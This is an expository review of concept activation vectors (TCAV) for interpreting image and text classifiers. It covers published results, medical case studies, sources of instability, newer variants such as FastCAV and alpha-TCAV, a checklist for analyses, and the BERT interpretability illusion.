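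With three or more concepts, each can be tested against all the others combined, for instance stripes against a mixture of dots and mesh. Many of the scores Kim and colleagues report are of this kind. Yeh and colleagues point out that relative scores show which of several concepts is most relevant, but not whether any of them is relevant. A high score for brown hair against black hair could also arise because black hair lowers the logit, rather than because brown hair raises it.

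### Results on GoogLeNet and Inception V3

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers of the mid-2010s. To check whether each CAV matched its name, they first ranked other pictures by how closely their activations aligned with it. The top three pictures of stripes for the "CEO" CAV were pinstripes, and the top three pictures of neckties for the "model women" CAV all showed women wearing neckties.

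These rankings show that the CAVs captured something sensible, but also that a CAV can include more than the concept it is named after. The CAV for "CEO" evidently included business clothes, so if a class had a high score for "CEO", one would need to test "suit" separately before concluding anything about executives.

As a second check, Kim and colleagues started with a random image and repeatedly adjusted it to move its activations further along a CAV. The resulting images contained recognisable knitted textures, corgis and huskies. Like the rankings, these images are evidence of what the CAV represents, not of whether any class prediction depends on it.

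The scores mostly agreed with common sense. Red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. A method has to get these cases right to be useful, but people could have guessed the results without it.

Two other results are more informative because they concern unintended associations. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, generated pictures to show what a network associated with various objects, and the picture of a dumbbell included an arm holding it. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures of each of several concepts and found that "arms" had the highest score for "dumbbell". Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, noticed that a network very often classified pictures of Asian people in red clothes as "ping-pong ball". Kim and colleagues tested concepts for several ethnic groups, including East Asian,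 and reported that the scores confirmed the link between the class and a particular race. The effect was stronger in the layers closest to the output, whereas textures such as stripes already influenced the scores in earlier layers.

In both cases, TCAV quantified something people had already noticed by looking at pictures. The agreement between two unrelated methods makes each finding more credible. However, a CAV represents whatever distinguishes its example pictures, and photos of different ethnic groups may also differ in clothing, background or lighting. "Red clothing" would be worth testing as a separate concept, since the original observation involved red clothes.

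Kim and colleagues also made two kinds of image that the network wrongly classified as zebras with near-total confidence. One was essentially random noise, and the other was a photo of something else with changes too small to see. In both cases, the pattern of TCAV scores differed from the pattern for real zebra photos, so the scores contained information about the image that the network's answer did not. They don't claim that this is enough to detect such adversarial images.

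All these results concern two networks that are now about a decade old. Wenkmann and Garreau have since computed CAVs for newer kinds of model, including a vision transformer, the image-and-text models CLIP and LLaVA, and a small language model. They studied how much the CAVs vary between runs, so their work shows that CAVs can be computed for these models, but not that the earlier findings apply to them.

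### The caption experiment

Checking whether a high score reflects what a network relies on requires a network for which the answer is already known. Kim and colleagues tested this with four networks trained on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a different level of caption noise. At a noise level of 30%, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the correct one. At 0%, a network could learn the classes from the captions alone, while at 100% the captions were useless.

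Kim and colleagues compared each network's TCAV scores for two concepts, the object and the caption, with its accuracy on pictures without captions. They derived the object CAV from pictures of the class and the caption CAV from pictures in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

For cabs, accuracy without captions and the object's score were both high at every noise level. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. The cucumber result is the stronger evidence. Moving activations towards those of typical cab photos should raise the cab logit, and this alone could produce a high score, but it would not explain why the score for cucumbers changed with the noise level.

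Kim and colleagues rightly call their ground truth approximate. Accuracy without captions measures how well a network can classify images without them, not how much it relies on them when they are present. A network might use the caption whenever there is one and the object only when there isn't. A more direct test would be to show it a cab captioned "cucumber" and see which class it predicts. The experiment also had only two concepts, both known in advance, and the researchers designed the data so that the two would compete. Someone testing an ordinary network doesn't know whether the concepts they have chosen to test include the one the network uses.

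### What people concluded from saliency maps

In the saliency-map study, the 50 participants saw maps from the networks trained at 0% and 100% noise. Each participant did six tasks about one of these networks, covering the three classes and two types of map, with four pictures per task.

Participants were right 52% of the time, and in more than half of the conditions they either saw no significant difference between object and caption or thought the wrong one was more important. When shown maps for the cab class from the network trained on correct captions, they rated the caption higher, although the network relied more on the object. Whenever one type of map led to the correct conclusion, the other type did not, so a person with only one map could not have known whether to trust it. This is good evidence against relying on either type of map to judge whether the object or the caption matters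 more to a network.

### Grading diabetic eye disease

Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, which is treatable damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The model, from *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), graded photos of the retina from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (the most severe). It was about 85% accurate, according to Kim's conference talk. The concepts were the signs doctors look for when they decide the level, such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels.

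At level 4, where the model was accurate, the scores were high for signs that doctors associate with that level and low for one that they don't. At level 1, the score was rightly high for microaneurysms, but it was also high for HMA, another aneurysm sign that is more typical of level 2. This fits the model's frequent mistake of grading level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

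The case shows how a specialist can use TCAV to find a possible cause of an error and describe it in medical terms. It is much weaker as a test of TCAV. Kim and colleagues took scores that agreed with medical knowledge as a sign that the model had learned the right things, and scores that disagreed as an explanation of its mistakes, so almost any pattern of scores would have fitted one of these readings. One could test the explanation by reducing the influence of HMA and checking whether the model made fewer mistakes at level 1, but they report no such test.

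Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, applied TCAV to another network trained for the same task. For each sign, they used 45 photos with it and 20 different sets of 45 photos without it. Severe cases tend to have many signs at once, so a CAV for one sign might simply have represented severe disease. To prevent this, Storås and Sundgaard balanced the other signs between the two groups.

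In this network, microaneurysms had the highest score at level 1, in line with the diagnostic criteria, and the growth of new blood vessels had the highest at level 4. At level 2, the top concept was unexpectedly a blood vessel abnormality that doctors mainly associate with level 3. Storås and Sundgaard found this abnormality in several level 2 photos. The network had also graded several level 3 photos as level 2. Checking the photos is useful because an odd score can result from the data as well as from a mistake in the network.

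In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) showed five experienced gastroenterologists several kinds of explanation for a network that detects abnormalities in images of the gut. For the class "abnormal", the concept "polyp" had a TCAV score of 1 in every run, while "instrument" failed the significance test. Three doctors had a positive impression of the TCAV scores and two had a negative one. One found that the scores contained too little information, while another thought they were useful for checking whether the network used the right patterns. Storås and colleagues concluded that none of the explanation methods was ready for clinical use, though they could help the models' developers.

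## Choosing concept examples and checking that the score is stable

A TCAV score depends not only on the network but also on which pictures the researcher chooses to illustrate the concept, which pictures they contrast these with, and which layer they examine. The usual significance test varies only the random contrast pictures, so it can't show whether other reasonable choices would have led to a different conclusion.

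### Swapping the concept dataset

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explains the same network, a ResNet18 that sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene, with two concept datasets. The datasets are ADE20k, with 19,733 pictures, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both are parts of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts, so a researcher could reasonably use either.

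They first fitted a simple explanation that predicts the network's answer from a weighted sum of the concepts in a picture. With ADE20k, the top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. Network dissection also gave very different labels to 60 of the 123 units they compared when the dataset changed. For example, it labelled one unit a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

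For TCAV, they trained CAVs for 32 concepts on each dataset and measured the cosine similarity between the two CAVs for each concept. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average was only about 0.08, although the classifiers worked well on their own datasets. Their average scores were 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two CAVs for the same concept can therefore point in almost unrelated directions even when both pass the accuracy check.

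The datasets may not account for the whole difference. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) kept the concept pictures fixed and changed only the random ones, and the standard method produced CAVs with an average similarity of 0.22 to 0.45, depending on the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared only the directions of the CAVs, not the resulting TCAV scores.

They suspect the cause is what else the pictures contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures but 0.5% of ADE20k's. They recommend concept pictures that resemble the network's training data and warn that an explanation may not hold for other kinds of picture. This advice limits where concept pictures can come from, and it is hard to follow because few large datasets have concept labels.

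### What the classifier has learned

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed that a classifier can be accurate even when its CAV doesn't represent the intended concept. They trained a classifier on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then ran it on more pictures without horses, collected 50 that it wrongly classified as horses, and trained a second classifier to recognise those. The second classifier's training pictures contained no horses, only things that look like horses or tend to appear near them.

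Across 148 concepts, these deliberately misdirected classifiers were still right 74% of the time about whether the real concept was present, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet". Some of this overlap may be legitimate, since an animal that the classifier mistakes for a horse may have a horse's legs and mane. But much of an ordinary CAV evidently represents the concept's usual surroundings. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend testing CAVs on hard examples, on altered pictures, and against the pixels that show the concept. Even without new software, a researcher can look through the classifier's false positives and see what they have in common.

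The network may also barely detect the concept. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" assumes that the network recognises toilets and uses them to recognise bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether this is plausible by training linear classifiers to detect Broden's concepts from a ResNet18's activations. They scored each classifier on how well it ranked pictures with the concept above those without it, correcting for how common the concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For the bird dataset CUB, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five main concepts in one explanation of it ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

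They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This is a sensible precaution, but the results don't prove that the harder concepts are irrelevant. The scene network was trained to recognise the classes, whereas the concepts were learned only by a linear classifier on its existing activations. A network could also recognise a bathroom by combining ten clues that are each unreliable.

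### How many concepts people can use

An explanation also has to be short enough for people to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online and showed them photos with either a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts or example pictures. Those given a list marked which concepts they could see. They found 71.7% of the concepts present when the list had 8, 61.0% when it had 16 and 56.8% when it had 32. The median time per photo rose from 17 to 46 seconds.

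The researchers then used these answers to calculate which of four classes the explanation favoured. This matched the network's choice about 64% of the time, however long the list was. People who saw only example pictures guessed the network's choice 60% of the time and needed less than 12 seconds per photo, so the concepts offered little advantage.

When participants could choose between simpler explanations and more accurate ones, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. The recommended limit of 32 is based on this result. The limit is rough because there was no option between 32 and 64, and nobody tried to recognise more than 32 concepts. The participants also knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. Still, some methods use hundreds of concepts, far more than these participants wanted.

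### Layers, related concepts and position

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examined three further problems with CAVs. Many of their experiments used Elements, a dataset of artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes. They defined the classes themselves, so they knew which concepts an accurate network had to use.

TCAV can give opposite results at different layers. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although the network encoded shapes well at both. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photos, stripes appeared to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but not at earlier ones.

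To see why, let *f* be the part of the network between two layers, *a* the activations at the earlier layer, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ the CAVs at the two layers. The CAVs have the same effect if, for every input,

*f*(*a* + *v*₁) = *f*(*a*) + *v*₂

This is possible if *f* is linear. Nicolson and colleagues prove that otherwise the non-linear part of *f* must repeat exactly with every step of *v*₁, which is very unlikely in a real network. They suggest that CAVs at different layers represent different aspects of a concept.

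To measure how often this matters, they counted how many layers scored above and how many scored below the average for random CAVs. Their consistency measure is 1 if all layers fall on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the ResNet-50. However, 23% of the individual results for Elements and 14% for the ResNet-50 were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

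Scores tend to be more similar across layers near the output. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, used a type of CAV that is less sensitive to noise and found that scores from the last few layers mostly differed by less than 0.25 on average from those at the penultimate layer. They also point out that in many networks only a linear step separates the penultimate layer from the logits, so the gradient is the same for every photo. All photos then have the same sensitivity, and its sign determines whether the TCAV score for a single CAV is exactly 0 or 1. A score of 1 at this layer, even when calculated from hundreds of photos, is therefore no stronger evidence than the sensitivity of one photo.

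A CAV can also represent several concepts at once, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. In one version of Elements, triangles could be any colour, but only triangles could be red. "Red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was irrelevant to the class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it is unlikely to have relied on red. The score was high because the CAV for "red" partly pointed towards triangles. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that probes have the same weakness, since a concept's score includes the contribution of any concepts that occur with it.

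One can detect entanglement by calculating the cosine similarity between the concepts' CAVs and checking whether the results make sense. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" should not be similar unless the two concepts are related. Balancing the other concepts between the two sets of pictures, as Storås and Sundgaard did in their study of eye disease, can reduce entanglement.

The concept's position in the example pictures also matters, because a convolutional layer's CAV covers every position in the grid. If the stripes are always on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". To check for this, Nicolson and colleagues rearrange the CAV into the original grid and calculate the length of the part at each position. This gives a map of the positions that contribute most to the score. The map should be fairly even for a concept that can appear anywhere, and uneven for something like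 dark corners. CAVs for particular positions can also be useful. For the class "striped triangles on the left", "stripes on the left" had a high score, but "stripes on the right" often did no better than chance.

### A melanoma network with plausible scores

Nicolson and colleagues applied these checks to a network that detects melanoma, a type of skin cancer. The concepts were features that doctors look for, such as regular or irregular blood vessels. When the contrasting pictures were random, the classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time. When they instead used pictures that doctors had marked as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%.

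This seemed like an improvement, but the CAV for regular blood vessels was now most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels. Nicolson and colleagues think this happened because the two concepts had the same contrasting pictures. Both CAVs may have represented only visible blood vessels. A relative CAV for regular against irregular vessels would test the difference more directly.

Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores, although the TCAV scores themselves showed little sign of a problem. Many were consistent across layers, and irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect, so someone who looked only at the scores might have reported that the network reasoned like a dermatologist.

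*Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) warns that people can also manipulate the scores through their choice of contrasting pictures.

### Why more random pictures may not settle the score

Even with the right concept pictures, each new set of random pictures gives a slightly different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random pictures. Their experiments with images, tables and text agreed with this. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often levelled off as *N* grew, because the score depends only on whether each sensitivity is positive. A tiny change in the CAV can reverse the sign of a sensitivity that is close to zero.

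The earlier example with four zebra photos shows how this happens. The CAV was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a new random set turns it by about seven degrees, to (0.5, 0.866). The gradients stay the same, and the sensitivities change as follows:

| Photo | Sensitivity with (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity with (0.5, 0.866) | Smooth vote before | Smooth vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
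| B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| C | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.56 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Photo C's sensitivity changes by only 0.07, but it crosses zero, so the TCAV score rises from 0.75 to 1.00. With hundreds of photos, one sign change would barely affect the score. But all the photos share the same CAV, so many photos with sensitivities near zero can change sign together.

Wenkmann and Garreau therefore support the usual practice of averaging the scores from several random sets. With *s* independent sets, the variance of the average falls in proportion to 1/*s*. Someone with 2,000 random pictures would get a steadier score from 20 sets of 100 than from one run with all 2,000. For uses that need only a stable CAV, such as steering a network's output, they instead recommend putting as many pictures as possible into one run.

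### Smooth votes

α-TCAV, the method that Schnoor and colleagues introduced in 2026, addresses the jump itself. It replaces each photo's yes-or-no vote with Φ(α*S*), where *S* is the photo's sensitivity and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A sensitivity of zero gives a vote of 0.5, and a strongly positive one gives a vote near 1. The number α sets the steepness of the curve. As α grows, the votes approach those of ordinary TCAV, and as it shrinks, they all approach 0.5.

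The last two columns of the table use α = 5. Photo C's vote rises from 0.38 to 0.52 instead of from 0 to 1, while photo B's falls slightly. The average rises only from 0.74 to 0.76.

Schnoor and colleagues advise basing α on how much each photo's sensitivity would vary if one trained the CAV on new examples, rather than choosing it arbitrarily. One estimates the standard deviation of the sensitivity and divides the sensitivity by it before applying Φ. If photo B's sensitivity of 0.04 had a standard deviation of 0.04, the ratio would be 1 and the vote would be Φ(1), or 0.84. Under their assumptions, this is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

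They also advise using all the examples to train one CAV, rather than dividing them among several. A CAV trained on a fifth of the examples has a standard deviation about √5 times as large, or 0.09 in this case. If the true sensitivity were 0.04, such a CAV would give a positive result only about 67% of the time. Averaging many of them would make the score steadier but would also pull it towards 0.5. Dividing each ratio by √(*s* − 1) gives a score with the same expected value as the average of *s* runs and no larger variance.

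This recommendation doesn't conflict with Wenkmann and Garreau's because the two apply to different scores. With yes-or-no votes, averaging several runs is still the best way to handle borderline photos. A single CAV is preferable only with smooth votes. The theoretical guarantees assume that the errors follow a normal distribution.

Schnoor and colleagues tested their method on bird photos with ten concepts and ten species. It reduced the variance from sampling but hardly changed the ranking of the concepts. It also could not correct a misleading CAV, because smooth votes don't improve the concept pictures. Some features are more common in certain species, so a CAV for a feature may partly represent the species. Balancing the species sometimes considerably changed the share of photos with positive sensitivities.

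### What FastCAV changes

With FastCAV, Schmalwasser and colleagues find the CAV from average activations instead of training a classifier. They take the direction from the average for all the pictures to the average for the concept pictures. Suppose there are equal numbers of striped and random pictures, with averages of (5, 6) and (2, 2). The overall average is (3.5, 4), and the direction from there to the striped average is (1.5, 2). Dividing by its length of 2.5 gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8).

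This method was on average 46 times as fast as the standard one, with similar accuracy. It was also more stable. When the random pictures changed, the resulting CAVs had a similarity of 0.60 to 0.83, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 for the standard method. Aslam and colleagues likewise attribute much of the variation in TCAV scores to the choice of classifier. The speed makes it practical to test many layers and random sets, which previously took a lot of computation for large networks.

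The two methods are mathematically equivalent only under strong assumptions, including that the activations vary equally in all directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 pictures per concept. They did not test whether FastCAV reduces entanglement or disagreement between layers. FastCAV may not prevent entanglement, because the average of the concept pictures includes whatever else they have in common.

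### A checklist for a TCAV analysis

The order of these checks matters, because a stable score is of no use if the CAV represents the wrong thing.

| Step | What to check | Symptom of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the concept pictures with the network's training data, and repeat the analysis with concept pictures from another source. | The conclusion changes with the source. |
| 2 | Test the classifier on new pictures. | Accuracy is close to 50%, so the CAV may be meaningless. |
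| 3 | Look through the classifier's false positives. | They share a background or object that is not part of the concept. |
| 4 | Calculate the cosine similarity between the CAVs for all the concepts. | Opposite or unrelated concepts have similar CAVs. |
| 5 | For a convolutional layer, map the length of the CAV at each position. | A concept that could appear anywhere depends on one part of the picture. |
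| 6 | Repeat the analysis at several layers. | The influence is positive at some layers and negative at others. |
| 7 | Check whether only a linear step follows the chosen layer. | Every single-CAV score is exactly 0 or 1. |
| 8 | Repeat with at least ten random sets, and compare the scores with those of random CAVs. | The scores fall on both sides of 0.5, or random CAVs do equally well. |
| 9 | Look at the sizes of the sensitivities as well as their signs. | Many are close to zero, so a small change in the CAV could reverse them. |
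| 10 | Count the concepts in the final explanation. | There are more than about 32, or readers can't recognise them in the pictures. |

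## Applying concept tests to text classifiers

A text classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative has layers, activations and logits like an image classifier, so TCAV's formulas apply to it unchanged. Good examples of a concept are harder to find in text than in images. A picture can be filled with stripes, but a sentence of praise also has a subject, a length, a style and a particular set of words, and a CAV can reflect any of these.

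### Positive adjectives in film reviews

A tutorial from Captum, the library used in the earlier zebra example, tests a small convolutional network trained on IMDb film reviews. The network accepts exactly seven tokens, so the code cuts longer texts and pads shorter ones. Three convolutional layers detect patterns of three, four and five tokens. The network keeps each filter's highest activation and combines these into a single sentiment score.

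The examples of the concept "positive adjectives" are phrases such as "so good", surrounded by full stops. The phrases appear in different positions, so that the CAV doesn't depend on where they occur. The contrasting "neutral" examples are five sets of random fragments of poems, and each set gives a separate CAV.

The tutorial uses the layers for four- and five-token patterns to test three positive sentences, such as "We loved that show!". Positive adjectives score consistently high in both layers when compared with each of the five neutral sets. For three negative sentences, such as "It is a terrible movie!", positive adjectives score lower than the neutral sets.

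This establishes little, partly because a TCAV score computed on three sentences can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Both layers work directly on the input, in parallel, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between an early and a late layer. The concept examples also differ from the poems in punctuation as well as sentiment, since most of their tokens are full stops, so the CAV may partly represent punctuation. The positive examples also include "grotesque", which is a negative word.

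The result for negative sentences is also odd. The network has only one output, so if positive adjectives simply raised it, they should raise it in negative sentences too. A low score implies that a small step towards positive adjectives would make a bad review look worse. The Captum example is meant only as a demonstration. A more informative test would put neutral and negative adjectives between the same full stops and use several hundred reviews.

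### Overlapping features of language

Google's Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) lets users define a concept by searching a dataset. *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a tutorial from PAIR, the Google team behind the tool, applies LIT to a film-review classifier based on BERT, a 2018 language model. A search for "acting", "actor" or "actress" found 28 sentences, and the concept built from them scored about 0.91 for positive sentiment. A concept based on the word "music" had no significant effect.

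PAIR suggests at least 15 examples per concept as a rule of thumb, though the right number depends on the model and the data. If there are too few, they may share features unrelated to the concept. For example, if every sentence about music is favourable, the CAV will represent praise as well as music. This problem could also explain the 0.91, if most of the 28 sentences praise the acting. One could check this by using equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable sentences about acting.

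PAIR also recommends reading the chosen sentences and checking which sentences in the dataset are most similar to the CAV. If these checks reveal an unwanted feature, one can add contrasting examples that have that feature but not the concept, such as glowing sentences that don't mention music.

With text, the two sets can sometimes be matched almost perfectly. The tutorial replaces "actor" with "actress" in every sentence that contains it and calculates a relative CAV between the two versions, which differ only in that word. The difference had no significant effect on sentiment.

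### Words, sentences or documents

A concept example can be a word, a sentence or a whole document. Single words contain the least irrelevant content, but they are unlike the texts that a classifier normally receives. In *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022), Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues compromised by putting adjectives into the sentence "They are ___." They chose 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment and tested a toxic-comment classifier based on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They also added these sentences to random tweets and measured how much the predicted probability of toxicity rose.

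| Concept | TCAV score for toxicity | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Negative | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.01 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Very positive | 0 | −0.01 |
| Swear words | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Random tweets | 0 | 0.03 |
| Very negative and very positive, mixed | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Neutral adjectives scored 0 in the same sentence, so the sentence can't explain the high scores. The rise in probability is direct evidence that the classifier uses negative sentiment. The last row shows how TCAV can miss an effect. The mixed examples raised the probability almost as much as the negative ones, but they have no common direction for a CAV to represent. A low score can therefore mean that the examples don't share a single concept.

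A score of 0 here is also no evidence that a concept makes a text seem less toxic. Nejadgholi and colleagues made each CAV by averaging the activations of 50 examples, without any contrasting examples. With this method, random tweets score 0 rather than 0.5, probably because the average includes whatever all texts have in common.

The researchers then replaced the word "They" with the names of social groups. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, the toxicity scores stayed high even with very positive adjectives, which suggests that the classifier reacted to the group's name. They tested only this sentence form, so praise worded differently might give different results.

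Whole tweets are more natural examples but harder to control. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022), Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko used 100 tweets per concept. They first trained linear classifiers to separate these from random tweets, but the results depended so heavily on which random tweets they chose that the results weren't reproducible, so they used averages instead. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships Learned by Abusive Language* (2023) returns to linear classifiers but trains each one on a different sample of concept and random examples, so the spread of scores reflects the choice of both.

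One of the concepts was implicit anti-Asian abuse, meaning hostile tweets about the pandemic without open insults. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko used examples from two collections to test a classifier trained on older Wikipedia comments. The average score was 0.00 with one collection and 0.32 with the other, compared with 0.96 for explicit abuse. The classifier was also much worse at detecting abuse in a mostly implicit dataset than in a mostly explicit one. The low scores therefore matched a real weakness in the classifier, though their exact values depended on the collection.

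Vocabulary is especially hard to match. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) studied environmental, social and governance (ESG) topics, using 2,000 labelled sentences per topic from company reports and news. Some of the sentences were selected by keyword but could still be negative examples, as when "green" describes a traffic light. Even so, a classifier that used only words and word pairs recognised governance with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the best classifier trained on a language model's activations. Training a word-based classifier is a useful check on any concept dataset. If it separates the positive and negative examples almost perfectly, the CAV may represent little more than vocabulary.

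### Which tokens to read

Training a CAV usually requires one activation vector per text, but a language model's layer produces one for every token. Classifiers built on BERT normally base their prediction on a special classification token that BERT adds at the start of each text, so the studies above use that token's vector. Models that generate text, such as Llama, process it from left to right, so the last token is the usual choice because only its vector can draw on the entire text.

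One can also combine the tokens' activations. Suppose three tokens have the activations (0.2, 0), (1.4, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6). Using only the last token gives (0.2, 0.6). Mean pooling averages each coordinate and gives (0.6, 0.3), while max pooling takes the highest value of each and gives (1.4, 0.6). Mean pooling weakens a concept that appears in only a few tokens. Max pooling preserves it but is more sensitive to outliers.

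Hazenoot and colleagues compared these options in four language models with 8 to 31 billion parameters and found that none was always best. With Qwen-3-8B, accuracy for social topics was 90.3% with the last token, 91.1% with mean pooling and 92.2% with max pooling. For environmental topics, the last token was slightly more accurate than the other options, at 95.1%.

How the direction was found mattered more. A linear probe was more accurate than a more complex method in all twelve combinations of model and topic. The complex method trains a non-linear classifier and extracts the directions that most affect its output. The probe beat the strongest of these directions by an average of 4.3 percentage points, though only five of the twelve differences were statistically significant.

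The wording around the sentence also affected accuracy. Hazenoot and colleagues put each sentence into a prompt, such as a question about whether it discusses governance, so the last token belonged to the prompt rather than the sentence. Across seven versions of the prompt, including the bare sentence, accuracy varied by 7 to 9 points for the complex method and by 3 to 5 for the last-token probe. With mean pooling, the probe's accuracy varied by at most 2.4 points.

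The tests on longer texts used ten-sentence paragraphs that varied in how many sentences were about the topic. The rank correlation between this number and the mean-pooled probe's score was 0.82 to 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match in order, compared with 0.41 to 0.83 for the complex method. Mean pooling is therefore a sensible first choice for documents. All these figures measure how well a concept is encoded, not whether a classifier uses it.

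### Weighting tokens by attention

Reading every token separately avoids having to choose a pooling method, but it produces many sensitivities that must then be combined. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) weight these sensitivities by attention. BERT, Llama and most other current language models are transformers, in which each token receives information from other tokens at each layer. The attention weights determine how much it receives from each of them.

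If *aᵢ* is the attention that the classification token pays to token *i*, averaged over the layer's parallel attention calculations, *gᵢ* the gradient of the logit for that token's activations, and *v* the CAV, the sensitivity of a text with *N* tokens is

*S* = (1/*N*) Σ *aᵢ*(*gᵢ* · *v*)

The score is again the share of inputs for which *S* is positive. Suppose one token has a sensitivity of −0.5 and an attention weight of 0.1, and another has 0.2 and 0.9. The plain average is −0.15, but the weighted average is (−0.05 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.065, so weighting changes the result for this text from negative to positive.

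Eggen and colleagues chose this weighting because, in deeper layers, sensitivity was spread fairly evenly over the tokens while attention concentrated on a few. They tested the method only on an image transformer, whose tokens are patches of a picture. Its scores differed from those of ordinary TCAV, but there were no known correct scores to show which were better. They acknowledge that attention weights don't directly determine the output. For text, the method remains a proposal, and it still requires a good concept dataset.

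### Labelling units with linguistic concepts

Researchers have also tried to label single units in language models. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) surveys this work. The simplest method is to read the sentences that activate a unit most strongly. Mu and Andreas adapted network dissection to text by recording which sentences activated a unit and which contained a concept, then calculating the IoU over sentences instead of pixels. Other researchers trained probes and ranked units by their probe weights, or switched units off to see what changed.

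These methods found units for negation, for words that strengthen a sentiment, and for a word's position in the sentence. Concepts with a small, fixed vocabulary, such as articles or months, tended to involve few units, while nouns involved many. In one translation model, a unit had positive values for present-tense verbs and negative values for past-tense ones. Changing its value could switch a translation from present to past tense, so the model used the tense information encoded in this unit.

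Labels based on a unit's strongest examples depend on which texts the researchers searched. For example, when researchers generated new sentences to test a unit labelled "horse racing", they found that it responded to racing in general.

### The interpretability illusion for BERT

A label can also be wrong altogether. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. They ran these through BERT without training it for any particular task, and treated each of the classification token's 768 activations in the final layer as a neuron.

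The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences described events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had used only one of these collections would have found a clear label for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

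To see how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top-activating sentences for one of 25 neurons or one of 33 random directions in the activation space, and 29 sets contained random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Two people judged each set, and a pattern had to cover at least three sentences.

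| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 82% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 14% | 5.1 |

The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions gave patterns just as often as neurons did, unlike in AlexNet, where random directions were much harder to name than units. A convincing pattern in a direction's top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a direction in BERT's final layer has a meaning of its own.

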